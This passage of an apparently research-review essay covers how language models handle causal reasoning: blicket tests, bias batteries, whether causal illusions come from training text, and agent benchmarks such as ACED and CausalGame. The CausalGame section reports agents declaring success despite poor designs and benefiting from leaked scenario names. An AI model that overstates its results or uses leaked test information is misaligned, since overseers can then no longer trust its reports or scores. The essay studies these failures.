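| With the plan | 34 of 50 (68%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 14 of 50 |
| With the plan and monitors | 45 of 50 (90%) | 41 of 43 (95%) | 3 of 50 |

The plan improved reasoning under the new rule but not overall success. More thorough testing triggered the rule change more often, and the agent then often answered with the old rule before seeing that it had stopped working. The monitors largely fixed this, but the designers had written one specifically for rule changes, a possibility the agent might not have considered otherwise. The gain from the plan is also less certain because the researchers adopted the measure in the middle column only after an earlier run had shown that the agent stopped too soon.

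Claude without the scaffolding failed eight times after seeing the new rule at work, and each time it named all five objects as blickets. Taking objects off one at a time would have shown that two of them made no difference. The scaffolding gave no reliable benefit when the machine worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered.

### Where the gap could come from

Any learner that starts with single objects and stops early will solve more OR machines than AND machines, even if it doesn't prefer either rule. Adults and models that explore for themselves could both show this gap because both start with single objects, so the gap in models doesn't have to come from human text.

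This explanation doesn't cover two results from GX-Chen and colleagues. They compared each model with an agent that acted at random, which corrects for one rule being harder to explore than the other, and the best models still explored OR machines more efficiently. Most models also did worse on AND rules with ideal data, when the evidence was sufficient and they had no tests to choose, so limited evidence can't fully explain those models' difficulty with AND rules.

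Results from ideal data can't show whether a model does worse on AND rules because it expects OR rules or because it has trouble with the logic. With an OR machine, a model can often identify a blicket from a single test in which that object switched the machine on by itself. With an AND machine, it usually has to compare two tests, one with the object and one without. A model that is bad at such comparisons would do worse on AND rules even if it considered both rules equally likely.

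Even if models really do expect OR rules, they may not have picked this up from human error. If one cause is usually enough in practice, a model would learn to expect OR rules from accurate descriptions of everyday life. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also learned from a great deal of human text, yet they have little or no gap on these simple machines. If human text does create the preference, better reasoning or later training seems able to overcome it.

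The mirror-image tests in the first table could help distinguish errors of expectation from errors of logic. Researchers could show a model each object alone for an OR machine, and every set with one object missing for an AND machine. Each record contains four results and rules out all but one hypothesis. For the OR machine, the blickets are the objects that switch it on by themselves, and for the AND machine, they are the objects whose absence keeps it off. The logic is equally simple in both cases, so a model that did worse on the AND machine would probably be favouring OR rules.

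## Whether the errors come from training on human text

Models trained on human text don't pick up every human mistake about causes. Most models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* lacked the human errors about colliders, and GPT-5 showed only a small preference for OR machines. Each error therefore needs separate evidence that it came from the training text, and there is little such evidence for the causal illusion.

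### Tests of many biases at once

Most research on human biases in models uses batteries that test several biases together. In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a series of classic psychology experiments. In 2024, *CogBench* tested 35 models on ten measures from seven experiments, and later batteries are larger.

In 2024, Malberg and colleagues built a set of tests for 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases for each, and ran it on 20 models. As Itzhak and colleagues explain, each test compares a neutral prompt with one that adds something to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, the neutral prompt asks the model to choose an allocation level, while the other prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. It is positive if the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do.

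This method would suit the ineffective-medicine task. The score could be a model's rating when recovery is common minus its rating when recovery is rare. Shankar and colleagues' participants would score about 0.25, and a model that always answered 50 would score 0.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested more models on fewer biases, collecting 2.8 million multiple-choice answers from 45 models on eight biases. They found that between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers fitted the bias. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would produce a biased answer. If one option in four fits the bias, a model that guesses will choose it 25% of the time.

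*CogBias* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias: judgement, information processing, social bias and response bias, such as preferring an answer because of its position in a list. The families ranked in the same order in all three models, which the paper takes as a sign that the biases come from the models' architecture. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the shared order is equally good evidence that the biases come from that text.

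Neither Knipper and colleagues' eight biases nor the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' battery include contingency judgement, and none of the families in *CogBias* is specifically about causes. Itzhak and colleagues' scores for two small models, OLMo and T5, show why a model's average score probably wouldn't indicate how prone it is to causal illusions. The certainty effect is overvaluing a sure gain, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

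| | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

After fine-tuning, OLMo's average belief-bias score is close to zero, but the model has a strong human-like bias on invalid arguments and a fairly strong opposite bias on valid ones. If scores for two forms of belief bias can differ this much, an average over anchoring, framing and stereotyping is very weak evidence of how models judge contingency tables.

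Remedies don't transfer well from one bias to another either. In *CogBias*, prompts meant to reduce bias made the models' answers 40.5% less dependent on the order of the options, but lowered accuracy on the tests of judgement biases by 4.4%.

### What text could pass on

Keshmirian and colleagues expected models to pick up biases that show in how people use language, but not biases that people learn only through experience. Carro and colleagues applied this argument to causal illusions, which people typically form through experience. By this argument, models should be largely free of the illusion, but all three that Carro and colleagues tested rated useless medicines highly.

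People write about the beliefs they form. Someone takes a pill, feels better, credits the pill and says so online. A model trained on thousands of such stories could learn the same belief without having the experience itself.

This reply is right about some beliefs, but it doesn't explain the whole illusion. Training text could pass on a belief in a particular remedy, such as homeopathy, or a general expectation that medicines work. It could also pass on the habit behind the human error, which is giving too much weight to cases where the supposed cause and effect occur together.

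A belief in a particular remedy can't explain the high ratings for Glimber, because Carro and colleagues made Glimber up. A general expectation could raise the ratings of any medicine, even an invented one, but it wouldn't make them rise when more patients take the medicine. Only the habit would produce the full human pattern, and it is the hardest of the three to learn from text. The text would need to include both the data people had and the conclusions they drew, but an online testimonial usually contains only the conclusion and a single case.

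The argument from experience also has a weak premise. Chow and colleagues' participants still rated a useless drug above zero when they saw all the totals on one screen, so people can form the illusion from a written summary. A model that reads a list of patients gets something like experience, so it could form the illusion from the list itself, as simple associative learners do, whatever its training text contained.

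### The patients nobody writes about

Text could also mislead a model by leaving things out. People have little reason to write that they didn't take a remedy and got better anyway, or that they took one and nothing happened. Whether these omissions make a useless remedy look effective depends on which cases are missing.

Suppose 10,000 people take a useless remedy, 5,000 do not, and 80% of each group recover. The table shows two made-up ways they might write about it.

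| | Everyone | Reports, general silence | Reports, extra success stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took it and recovered | 8,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Took it and did not recover | 2,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Did not take it and recovered | 4,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Did neither | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the "general silence" column, people who didn't take the remedy write half as often as those who did, and people who didn't recover write a fifth as often as those who did. Most non-events go unreported, but ΔP is still zero because treated and untreated people underreport non-recovery to the same degree. In the last column, untreated people who recover hardly ever write, since they have no remedy to write about. As a result, the remedy appears to raise the recovery rate from 80% to 95%.

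In general, if r is the share of people in each cell who write about their case, reporting multiplies the odds ratio, (a × d)/(b × c), by

(r_a × r_d) / (r_b × r_c)

An odds ratio of 1 means no correlation. General silence leaves the odds ratio unchanged (a multiplier of 1), while extra success stories multiply it by 5. Text therefore creates a false correlation in the remedy's favour only if cases where someone took the remedy and recovered get more attention than the separate effects of taking the remedy and of recovering would explain.

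That seems likely for folk remedies, but nobody appears to have measured these shares or linked them to a model's errors, so this explanation is conjecture. Even general underreporting could mislead a reader who notices mainly the successes, because cases where the supposed cause and effect occur together make up 53% of real cases but 76% of reports.

### Repeated claims

There is much better evidence that models learn particular causal claims from text. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and BLOOM, two small models whose training text is public, in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. They counted how often the text stated a claim and asked the models whether it was true. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and the reverse claim appears 99 times.

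The models were generally more accurate about claims that appeared more often. When Feng and colleagues grouped claims by frequency, the rank correlation between frequency and OLMo's F1 score was 0.83 for one collection of claims and 0.97 for another. Frequency matters less for any single claim than these figures suggest, because averaging within groups hides the differences between claims. Common claims may also be easier for other reasons.

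Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they invented 100 causal claims using nonsense words such as "blaonge" and inserted them into 100,000 ordinary documents. Each claim appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. After further training on these documents, OLMo answered more accurately about the claims it had seen more often. In another version, every claim appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers also added its reverse or a denial. The more often the reversed claims or denials appeared, the less often OLMo said the original claim was true.

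The experiment tested only four frequencies, so it can't show the exact shape of the relationship. But the researchers set the frequencies themselves, so the results are direct evidence that repetition changes a model's causal beliefs. Repeating a false claim should likewise strengthen a model's belief in it, and a correction should weaken that belief.

Repetition mostly helps with well-known causes, because correct claims were about 12 times as common as incorrect ones in the two collections of training text. The ratio could be much lower for a popular remedy that doesn't work. Context in the prompt can also override a learned claim. GPT-4o accepted 69% of one set of claims without context, but only 27% when the prompt described a situation that made the link less likely. A list of patients could in principle override what a model learned about a medicine in training, if the model interprets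 the list correctly.

### Earlier, therefore cause

A model could also learn a general rule from text, such as "if one thing happens before another, it is the cause". People often make this mistake, which philosophers call the post hoc fallacy. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2 makes it too. The researchers trained the model on made-up scenarios about numbered events, using sentences like "event67 occurred prior to event71". The sentences gave the order of events but did not state that any event caused another. The researchers then checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the earlier event causing the later one, the later one causing the earlier one, or neither causing the other.

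At first, the model learned something even cruder. The table shows how often it chose the earlier event as the cause.

| | Question names the earlier event first | Question names the later event first |
|---|---|---|
| Training text always names the earlier event first | 93% | 2% |
| Training text always names the later event first | 0% | 100% |

The model's answers followed the order of the words, regardless of the order of the events. Larger versions of Llama 2 did the same. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this error comes from ordinary text, which tends to mention causes before their effects. They checked 40 familiar cause-and-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer, in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. When the two words appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time.

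That is a fairly weak tendency. In the experiment, the model relied much less on word order when as few as 10% of the training sentences used the opposite order, and about 39% of the mentions in the Pile do. Ordinary text therefore seems too varied to teach a model to rely heavily on word order, except for pairs of words that nearly always appear in the same order.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found that word order affected the causal answers of models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It attributes the effect to common patterns in the training text, but the experiment varied only the prompts.

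When Joshi and colleagues mixed the word orders, the post hoc fallacy appeared. The smallest Llama 2 chose "the earlier event causes the later one" over "it does not" for 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three-way question, larger versions made the error more often than smaller ones. The new training text contained no mention of causes, so the link between "earlier" and "cause" probably came from pretraining.

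This experiment comes closer than any other to showing that a model learned a human causal fallacy from general text, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. In all the test pairs, the earlier event really did cause the later one in the hidden structure that generated the scenarios. Causally linked events were also more likely to appear in the same scenario, so the model might have responded to how often they appeared together. Testing pairs that appear together equally often but have no causal link would settle this.

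Even if the model learned the fallacy from text, it may not have learned it from people's mistakes. Causes come before their effects, so a model could overgeneralise from accurate writing. The tendency was also easy to weaken. After the researchers added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others, the model usually answered that there was no causal link between pairs of events the statements hadn't covered.

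### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, and their results suggest that biases depend more on pretraining than on fine-tuning, though the difference is modest. They treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretrained base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Models with the same fine-tuning data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models with different fine-tuning data.

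Chance also played a part. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Some biases were near zero in one run and much stronger in another. Even when averaged over the three runs, the scores had a correlation with those of the original fine-tuned model of only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Part of this mismatch may come from the researchers' use of a training method that takes less compute. They did find the same grouping by pretrained base in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other people.

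Pretraining can shape a model's bias without the model copying that bias from people. If models simply copied human biases from their pretraining text, the biases should be visible before fine-tuning. Yet the pretrained OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on all three biases in the earlier table. The biases appeared after fine-tuning, and their direction depended on the base model. Pretrained models may be too poor at answering questions to show a bias, but the result doesn't fit simple copying very well. OLMo's score of −0.32 fits it even less, since people err in the opposite direction.

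The causal illusion was not among the 32 biases. Nobody seems to have given the medicine task to a pretrained model and several fine-tuned versions of it, which would be a useful first step.

### Real rates and recent events

Text might also contain enough accurate statistics to correct a mistaken belief. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately models answer questions about such statistics, using ten sources of data on the US population. One question was how likely a 16-year-old is to have used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the real figures, and a score of 0 means they are no better than a crude guess.

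When asked for a probability, the best open models scored 41 on average on questions that depended on one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions that depended on several. The best scores fell to 22 and 17 when the researchers asked whether a person with those characteristics had used marijuana and measured how likely the model was to answer "yes". That method is too harsh, because most 16-year-olds haven't used marijuana, so a confident "no" is a reasonable answer about any one of them.

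GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, did better than the open models on 63 of the questions with several characteristics. But no model scored much higher than 46, which is what someone would have scored if they knew only the overall rate and assumed it was the same in every group.

The score can't show how well the models estimated differences between groups, which are what ΔP measures. Suppose the true rates in two equally large groups are 20% and 10%. A model that answers 30% and 20% gets the difference exactly right but scores 33, while one that answers 15% for both misses the difference and scores 67. These models estimated the actual rates poorly, but their estimates of the differences may have been better than their scores suggest. Subtracting each model's answers for two groups and comparing the result with the true difference would show how much better.

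In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models on causal questions about events too recent for the models to have read about. The questions were based on texts published after January 1, 2024, and the models' training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023. All four models did much worse on these questions than on older causal questions. Claude 3 Opus, whose training data was the most recent, got less than 70% right on the harder set.

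Chi and colleagues conclude that these models mainly retrieve causal knowledge and do little real causal reasoning. But they designed the harder set to include misleading false causes, so its questions differed from the older ones in difficulty as well as date. Testing a model on the same kind of question about news from before and after its cut-off would separate the effect of date from that of difficulty. The results also concern the source of a model's correct answers, so they bear on the causal illusion only indirectly. They suggest that a model with nothing to retrieve about Glimber might rely on the wording of the prompt instead.

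### Explanations that don't need human errors

The prompts in Carro and colleagues' medicine task hinted at an answer. They stated that the crisis caused by the illness "can potentially be resolved immediately" with Glimber, and the model was then asked how effective Glimber was. A model that tends to agree with its user could take this as a cue. The prompts about acupuncture and paracetamol were more cautious, describing a treatment that "may have the potential" to help and stating that the model needed to verify this. Ratings were slightly higher for the invented and unnamed treatments, whose prompts had the stronger wording. Agreement with the prompt would explain the difference, although the treatments differed in other ways too.

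A preference for the middle of the scale could explain many of Claude's and Gemini's answers, but it explains GPT-4o-Mini's average of 76 less well.

Random miscounting can't account for ratings this high, though the models may have miscounted, since the lists had up to 100 patients and they had to answer without any working. Suppose a model estimates the recovery rates with and without the medicine, making independent errors that are equally likely to affect either rate. It then subtracts the second rate from the first and answers with the result, or with 0 if the result is negative. Its average rating will be highest if each estimate is equally likely to be 0% or 100%. A quarter of the time, it will estimate 100% with the medicine and 0% without, and answer 100. The rest of the time it will answer 0, so its average will be 25. All three models averaged more than that, and real counting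 errors would be far smaller than the ones assumed here.

Miscounting could still matter if it affected some groups of patients more than others. A model that regularly undercounted untreated patients who recovered would overrate the medicine, much as people do when they neglect those patients. But the length of the list could cause this undercounting without any influence from human text.

These explanations make different predictions about how a model's rating of a useless medicine should change.

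| Explanation | Recovery becomes more common | List becomes ten times longer, same proportions | Prompt says that doctors doubt the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on joint presence | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Expecting medicines to work | Rises a little | Falls | May fall |
| Lopsided miscounting | Depends on which patients it misses | Probably rises | Stays the same |
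| Preferring the middle of the scale | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Agreeing with the prompt | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model, so real results would probably be less clear-cut than those in the table. Exaggerated headlines differ from the other errors because models have journalism to imitate, as Carro and colleagues point out. But nobody has tested whether changing the amount of exaggeration in the training text changes the headlines models write.

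### Changing the training text

Even a model that clearly gave too much weight to joint presence might not have copied the habit from people. An extension of Feng and colleagues' experiment could test this. Researchers would invent a hundred useless remedies and add stories about them to ordinary documents. One copy of a model would train on stories in realistic proportions, including some about people who took a remedy and stayed ill and some about people who recovered without it. Another copy would train on the same number of stories, nearly all about people who took a remedy and recovered. In both sets, the people who recovered after taking a remedy would credit it.

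Both copies would then say whether the hundred remedies work, and rate contingency tables for a new remedy that appeared in neither set of stories. If the copy trained on success stories was more inclined to say that the hundred remedies work, it would have learned particular beliefs from text, which Feng and colleagues' results already suggest is possible. If that copy rated the new remedy higher whatever the table showed, it would have learned to expect remedies to work. If it also gave more weight than the other copy to cases where the remedy and recovery occurred together, it would have learned from text the habit behind the human illusion. There is so far no direct evidence that models learn this habit from text.

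## Advising on what to change in a confounded system

People who ask a scientist for advice often want to know what to change to fix something that has stopped working. Their records contain many correlations, some due to confounders, which the blicket machine did not have. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave language models made-up problems of this kind. In each, the output of a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward has dropped, and an agent (a model that can take actions) has 15 experiments to find out why before it must recommend a fix.

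### One failing greenhouse

The agent starts with a report that lists about 25 controls it can change and 26 signals it can measure. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting stops plants from taking up micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can't observe the nutrient problem, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, which is a sign of the problem.

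Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and three other controls lower yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys that correlate with yield only through a hidden confounder, the group in which each unit was planted.

The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run code on the data. Setting irrigation to 25.6 pulses raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

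The benchmark assigns causal roles to the controls at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. For example, irrigation might do nothing in another greenhouse. The agent therefore has to experiment, but it also can't use knowledge that a real adviser would use.

The score for a fix is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

benefit = (output with the fix − output with no change) / (output with the best fix − output with no change)

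A harmful fix scores 0, and a fix needs at least 0.9 to pass. If the typical unit's figures were averages, a fix would have to raise the yield by at least 315 of the possible 350 grams. One that raised it to 950 grams would score 0.74 and fail, although most growers would welcome the increase.

The agent must also explain the problem by naming the marker, the decoys and the direction in which each useful control works. Its average score on these items must be at least 0.8. With one useful control, an agent that missed one of the two decoys would still pass with (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83, but an agent that named the wrong marker would fail. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

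### Fix rates and a simple script

The first row of the table shows how often the three leading models were accepted. The other rows show how often their fixes passed.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix and explanation both pass | 43% | 32% | 17% |
| Fix passes, all worlds | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| Confounder makes a non-cause look causal | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Records leave out some units (selection) | 56% | 50% | 58% |
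| Correlation points the wrong way (reversal) | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Only a middle dose works | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were accepted in under 4% of worlds.

Opus's fix rates come from 540 worlds, 60 of each kind. The GPT models' rates come from only six worlds of each kind, with three attempts at each, so 56% and 39% are ten and seven successes out of 18. Results also vary between attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate on the same worlds was 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs.

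Opus did worse when the correlation was opposite to the true effect than when a confounder made something with no effect look causal, though the difference could be due to chance. It did just as badly when only a middle dose worked, so misleading correlations are only one of its difficulties.

A short script with no language model did about as well as the best agent. It takes one set of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose of one or two of them. It fixed 51% of the worlds that all the models attempted, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. It fixed 53% of all 540 worlds, compared with 37% for Opus.

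The script uses correlations to decide what to test, but bases its recommendation on the test results. It tries both directions, which protects it when a correlation has the wrong sign. It never fixed a world with two separate causes or one where the treatment harmed some units. On the other seven kinds of world, it succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 47% for Opus.

One advantage of the script is that it keeps all its data in memory, whereas the agents saw only the latest result and their own notes unless they ran code on the stored data. When the agents could see their full history, Opus's fix rate rose from 39% to 52% and GPT-6 Astra's from 50% to 65%. Much of Opus's deficit may therefore come from poor record-keeping. Still, an adviser that needs its full history to match a simple script offers little that the script doesn't.

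### Where the investigations stop

The researchers could grade every experiment as if it were a final answer, so they could see how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of worlds in which four models reached each step in their first run.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a useful control on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
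| Tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the problem | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

The two GPT-6 models rarely failed because of a misleading correlation. They tested the right control in the right direction in nearly nine out of ten worlds. When they failed, it was usually because they had the wrong dose or lacked a second control.

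Opus more often failed at an earlier step. In 41% of worlds it never tested a useful control separately, and in another 15% it tested one but not in the direction that helps. Misleading correlations could explain both problems, since a decoy can attract attention and a reversed correlation can suggest the wrong direction. But the record doesn't show why the agent chose its tests, and an agent that changed several controls at once got no credit for testing a useful one.

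Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. Some gap is natural because several different changes can compensate for a fault that has only one correct diagnosis.

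A lack of evidence doesn't explain the wrong diagnoses. For 43 of the 60 organisms in the full study, an experiment could rule out at least one rival explanation. The seven models ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet made the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models records of earlier investigations. When the record also stated two possible causes and what each predicted for every experiment, the models identified the right cause 88–100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%. The models could find the decisive result but had trouble working out what each possible cause implied. Listing explanations and crossing off those that fail helped models with the blicket machine, but it would help a model with this weakness less.

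### When the question is already clear

In a second part of ACED, the task states which causal question the agent must answer. On the simplest questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of 17 models got at least 96% right in at least one tested set-up. Models that had to guess without data got about half right.

In a harder set of 70 tasks, models had to identify all the causes of something, or an action that met certain conditions. One task was to improve early detection of a disorder without causing more false alarms. An expanded panel of tests raised detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left the burden of false alarms essentially unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of these tasks right in its best set-up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%.

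Gemini could therefore answer most causal questions that someone else posed, but it almost never repaired a failing system. A high score on a benchmark that supplies the questions is weak evidence that a model can advise someone who doesn't yet know what to ask.

Letting models run code raised accuracy on the harder tasks for seven models and lowered it for ten. GPT-6 Astra improved from 64% to 77%, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 53% to 19%. The agents had only four turns, and writing code used some of them. When the researchers limited data instead of turns, the coding agent did better on decision tasks for eight of nine models, by 7 points on average. Every agent in the repair task could run code, so those results don't show how much running code helped.

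### Drones that come back with broken antennas

*CausalGame*, by a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 models on data with hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error. Each model designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits a final design for a fleet of 1,000.

In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help enemies find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive more often. The agent can inspect only the survivors. It sees many broken antennas and may decide to strengthen them, which lowers survival. In the other family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude correlates with survival without causing it.

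| | Drones that survived |
|---|---|
| Starting design, unchanged | 49% |
| Random designs | 52% |
| Random tests, then a model's analysis | 57.5% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.5) | 68% |
| Best possible designs | 78–85% |

The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leading ones in ACED.

When the researchers removed the selection bias, the agents' average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. Models that received all the data at once and ran no experiments improved by a similar amount, from 65.4% to 72.6%. Experimenting did not protect the agents from the bias, although it gave them a chance to check what the survivors seemed to show.

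The distance from the best possible design exaggerates the models' errors. The researchers calculated the best designs from the hidden equations, but an agent has only 200 drones to learn from. If it used all 200 to compare two designs with survival rates near 70%, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 13 percentage points. None of the simple baselines shows how well a competent analyst could do with the same number of drones, so ACED's script is a better comparison.

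A small budget could also explain some behaviour that the researchers count as failure. In about 10% of antenna sessions, the agent found a good antenna setting but submitted a worse one. This may be because a good design can easily look bad by chance when there are only 20 drones in a batch. In 74% of sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part, but holding some parts fixed is how one finds out what the others do.

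The agents' written explanations were poor. The language models that graded the sessions gave any credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of them. In 39 sessions, agents declared success even though their designs fell well short of the target.

Because of a leak in the software, some agents found the name of their scenario, which could include a phrase such as "deployment zone trap". Average survival was 18.5 points higher in those trials than in trials run after the researchers removed the name. The models may be able to handle a trap once it is pointed out to them.

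### The missing comparison with people

ACED and CausalGame measure how reliable models are, but they can't show that models inherited an error from humans, because neither tested people. A human scientist with 15 experiments might also miss the second cause or the right dose.

Human advisers make the mistake these tests are designed to expose. In Charles and Kendall's *Causal Narratives* (2025), people looked at a dataset and wrote advice for later participants. Many mistook correlation for causation, and their advice led recipients into systematic errors. Giving models the same datasets and request would allow a direct comparison. If other people then acted on both kinds of advice, the experiment would also show whether human or model mistakes do more harm.

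### Advice that outlasts the adviser

A person who takes bad advice from a model may keep making the same error without the model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a made-up medical task. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a disease, using a simple rule about which colour was more common. Some also saw a recommendation from a supposed AI, which was always wrong for images with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right for all others.

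The table shows how often people misjudged those images in two experiments with about 200 participants each.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it. They also tended to make the same mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Practising alone first did not prevent this, and noticing the errors was not enough either, since 81% of people in Experiment 3 said they had noticed some.

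The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments don't show how long the habit lasts. The participants were students and online volunteers, not doctors, and they judged images, which is very different from deciding whether a treatment works. A separate article, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reports that in several other kinds of task, people became more biased after repeated contact with biased AI.

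Warning people about AI errors helps to some extent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), some participants learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They misjudged 13% of the critical images while using the AI, compared with 29% for participants who had received no information. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 7% and 19%, but this difference was not statistically reliable. In a later experiment, people who had read a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

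Students also accept a lot of wrong advice from real chatbots. In Ren's *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), 342 students answered reasoning questions, some with help from ChatGPT. Those with help accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, or 39.7% if they first answered a short prompt to reflect. AI advice can also reduce human biases, depending on the bias and how the AI presents its advice, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an experiment with 3,793 adults. It tested four biases, including anchoring and sunk costs, but none of them concerned cause and effect.

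As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether people act on a mistaken causal claim from a language model and go on believing it. Okumura measured the advice but had no one follow it. The medicine task gives some reason to expect such beliefs to last, because people who already believed in a useless treatment had trouble noticing one that worked.

### Policy questions

There is little evidence on policy advice. Okumura's scenarios are about business management, and ACED's "Labor & Policy" questions are about invented systems with policy-themed names. Models got about two thirds of the decisions in that group right, but the group seems to have only one list question, which was put to 17 models.

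Two benchmarks use real policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) sorts 40 published policy evaluations by whether the result was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models' reasoning about the cases depended on how intuitive the result was. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 744 published studies. Models must reason about an intervention and the assumptions needed to measure its effect. Models may have read many of these studies in training, so newer studies with counter-intuitive results would be a better test.

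Policy advisers might also use models to predict how the public would respond to a measure. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) found that models asked to play survey respondents reproduced the general pattern of people's answers but misjudged the effects of interventions. A model could correctly predict which groups support a policy and still be wrong about what would change their minds.

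There is little human data to compare the models with. In July, Keeble (2026) registered an experiment, *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?*, in which policymakers judge the causal credibility of evidence. Its results could serve as a human baseline if models answered the same questions.

### Did the tutoring work?

Suppose a head teacher tells a model that 142 of the 200 pupils in a tutoring programme passed their maths exam, and asks how to present this success to the school's governors. Okumura's models nearly always answered requests like this without naming a confounder. Okumura scored replies from 0 to 3 and counted a score of 2 or more as cautious. The replies below are invented.

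| Score | What the scale describes | A reply about the tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the correlation as causal | The programme works, so expand it. |
| 1 | Adds a vague reservation | Interpret these results with care. |
| 2 | Names a specific alternative explanation | Keener pupils may have signed up. |
| 3 | Asks for a control group or similar | Choose pupils by lottery and compare. |

All four replies leave out a basic question: how many of the other pupils passed? Suppose the head teacher looks it up.

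| | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored | a = 142 | b = 58 |
| Not tutored | c = 71 | d = 29 |

ΔP = 142/200 − 71/100 = 0.71 − 0.71 = 0

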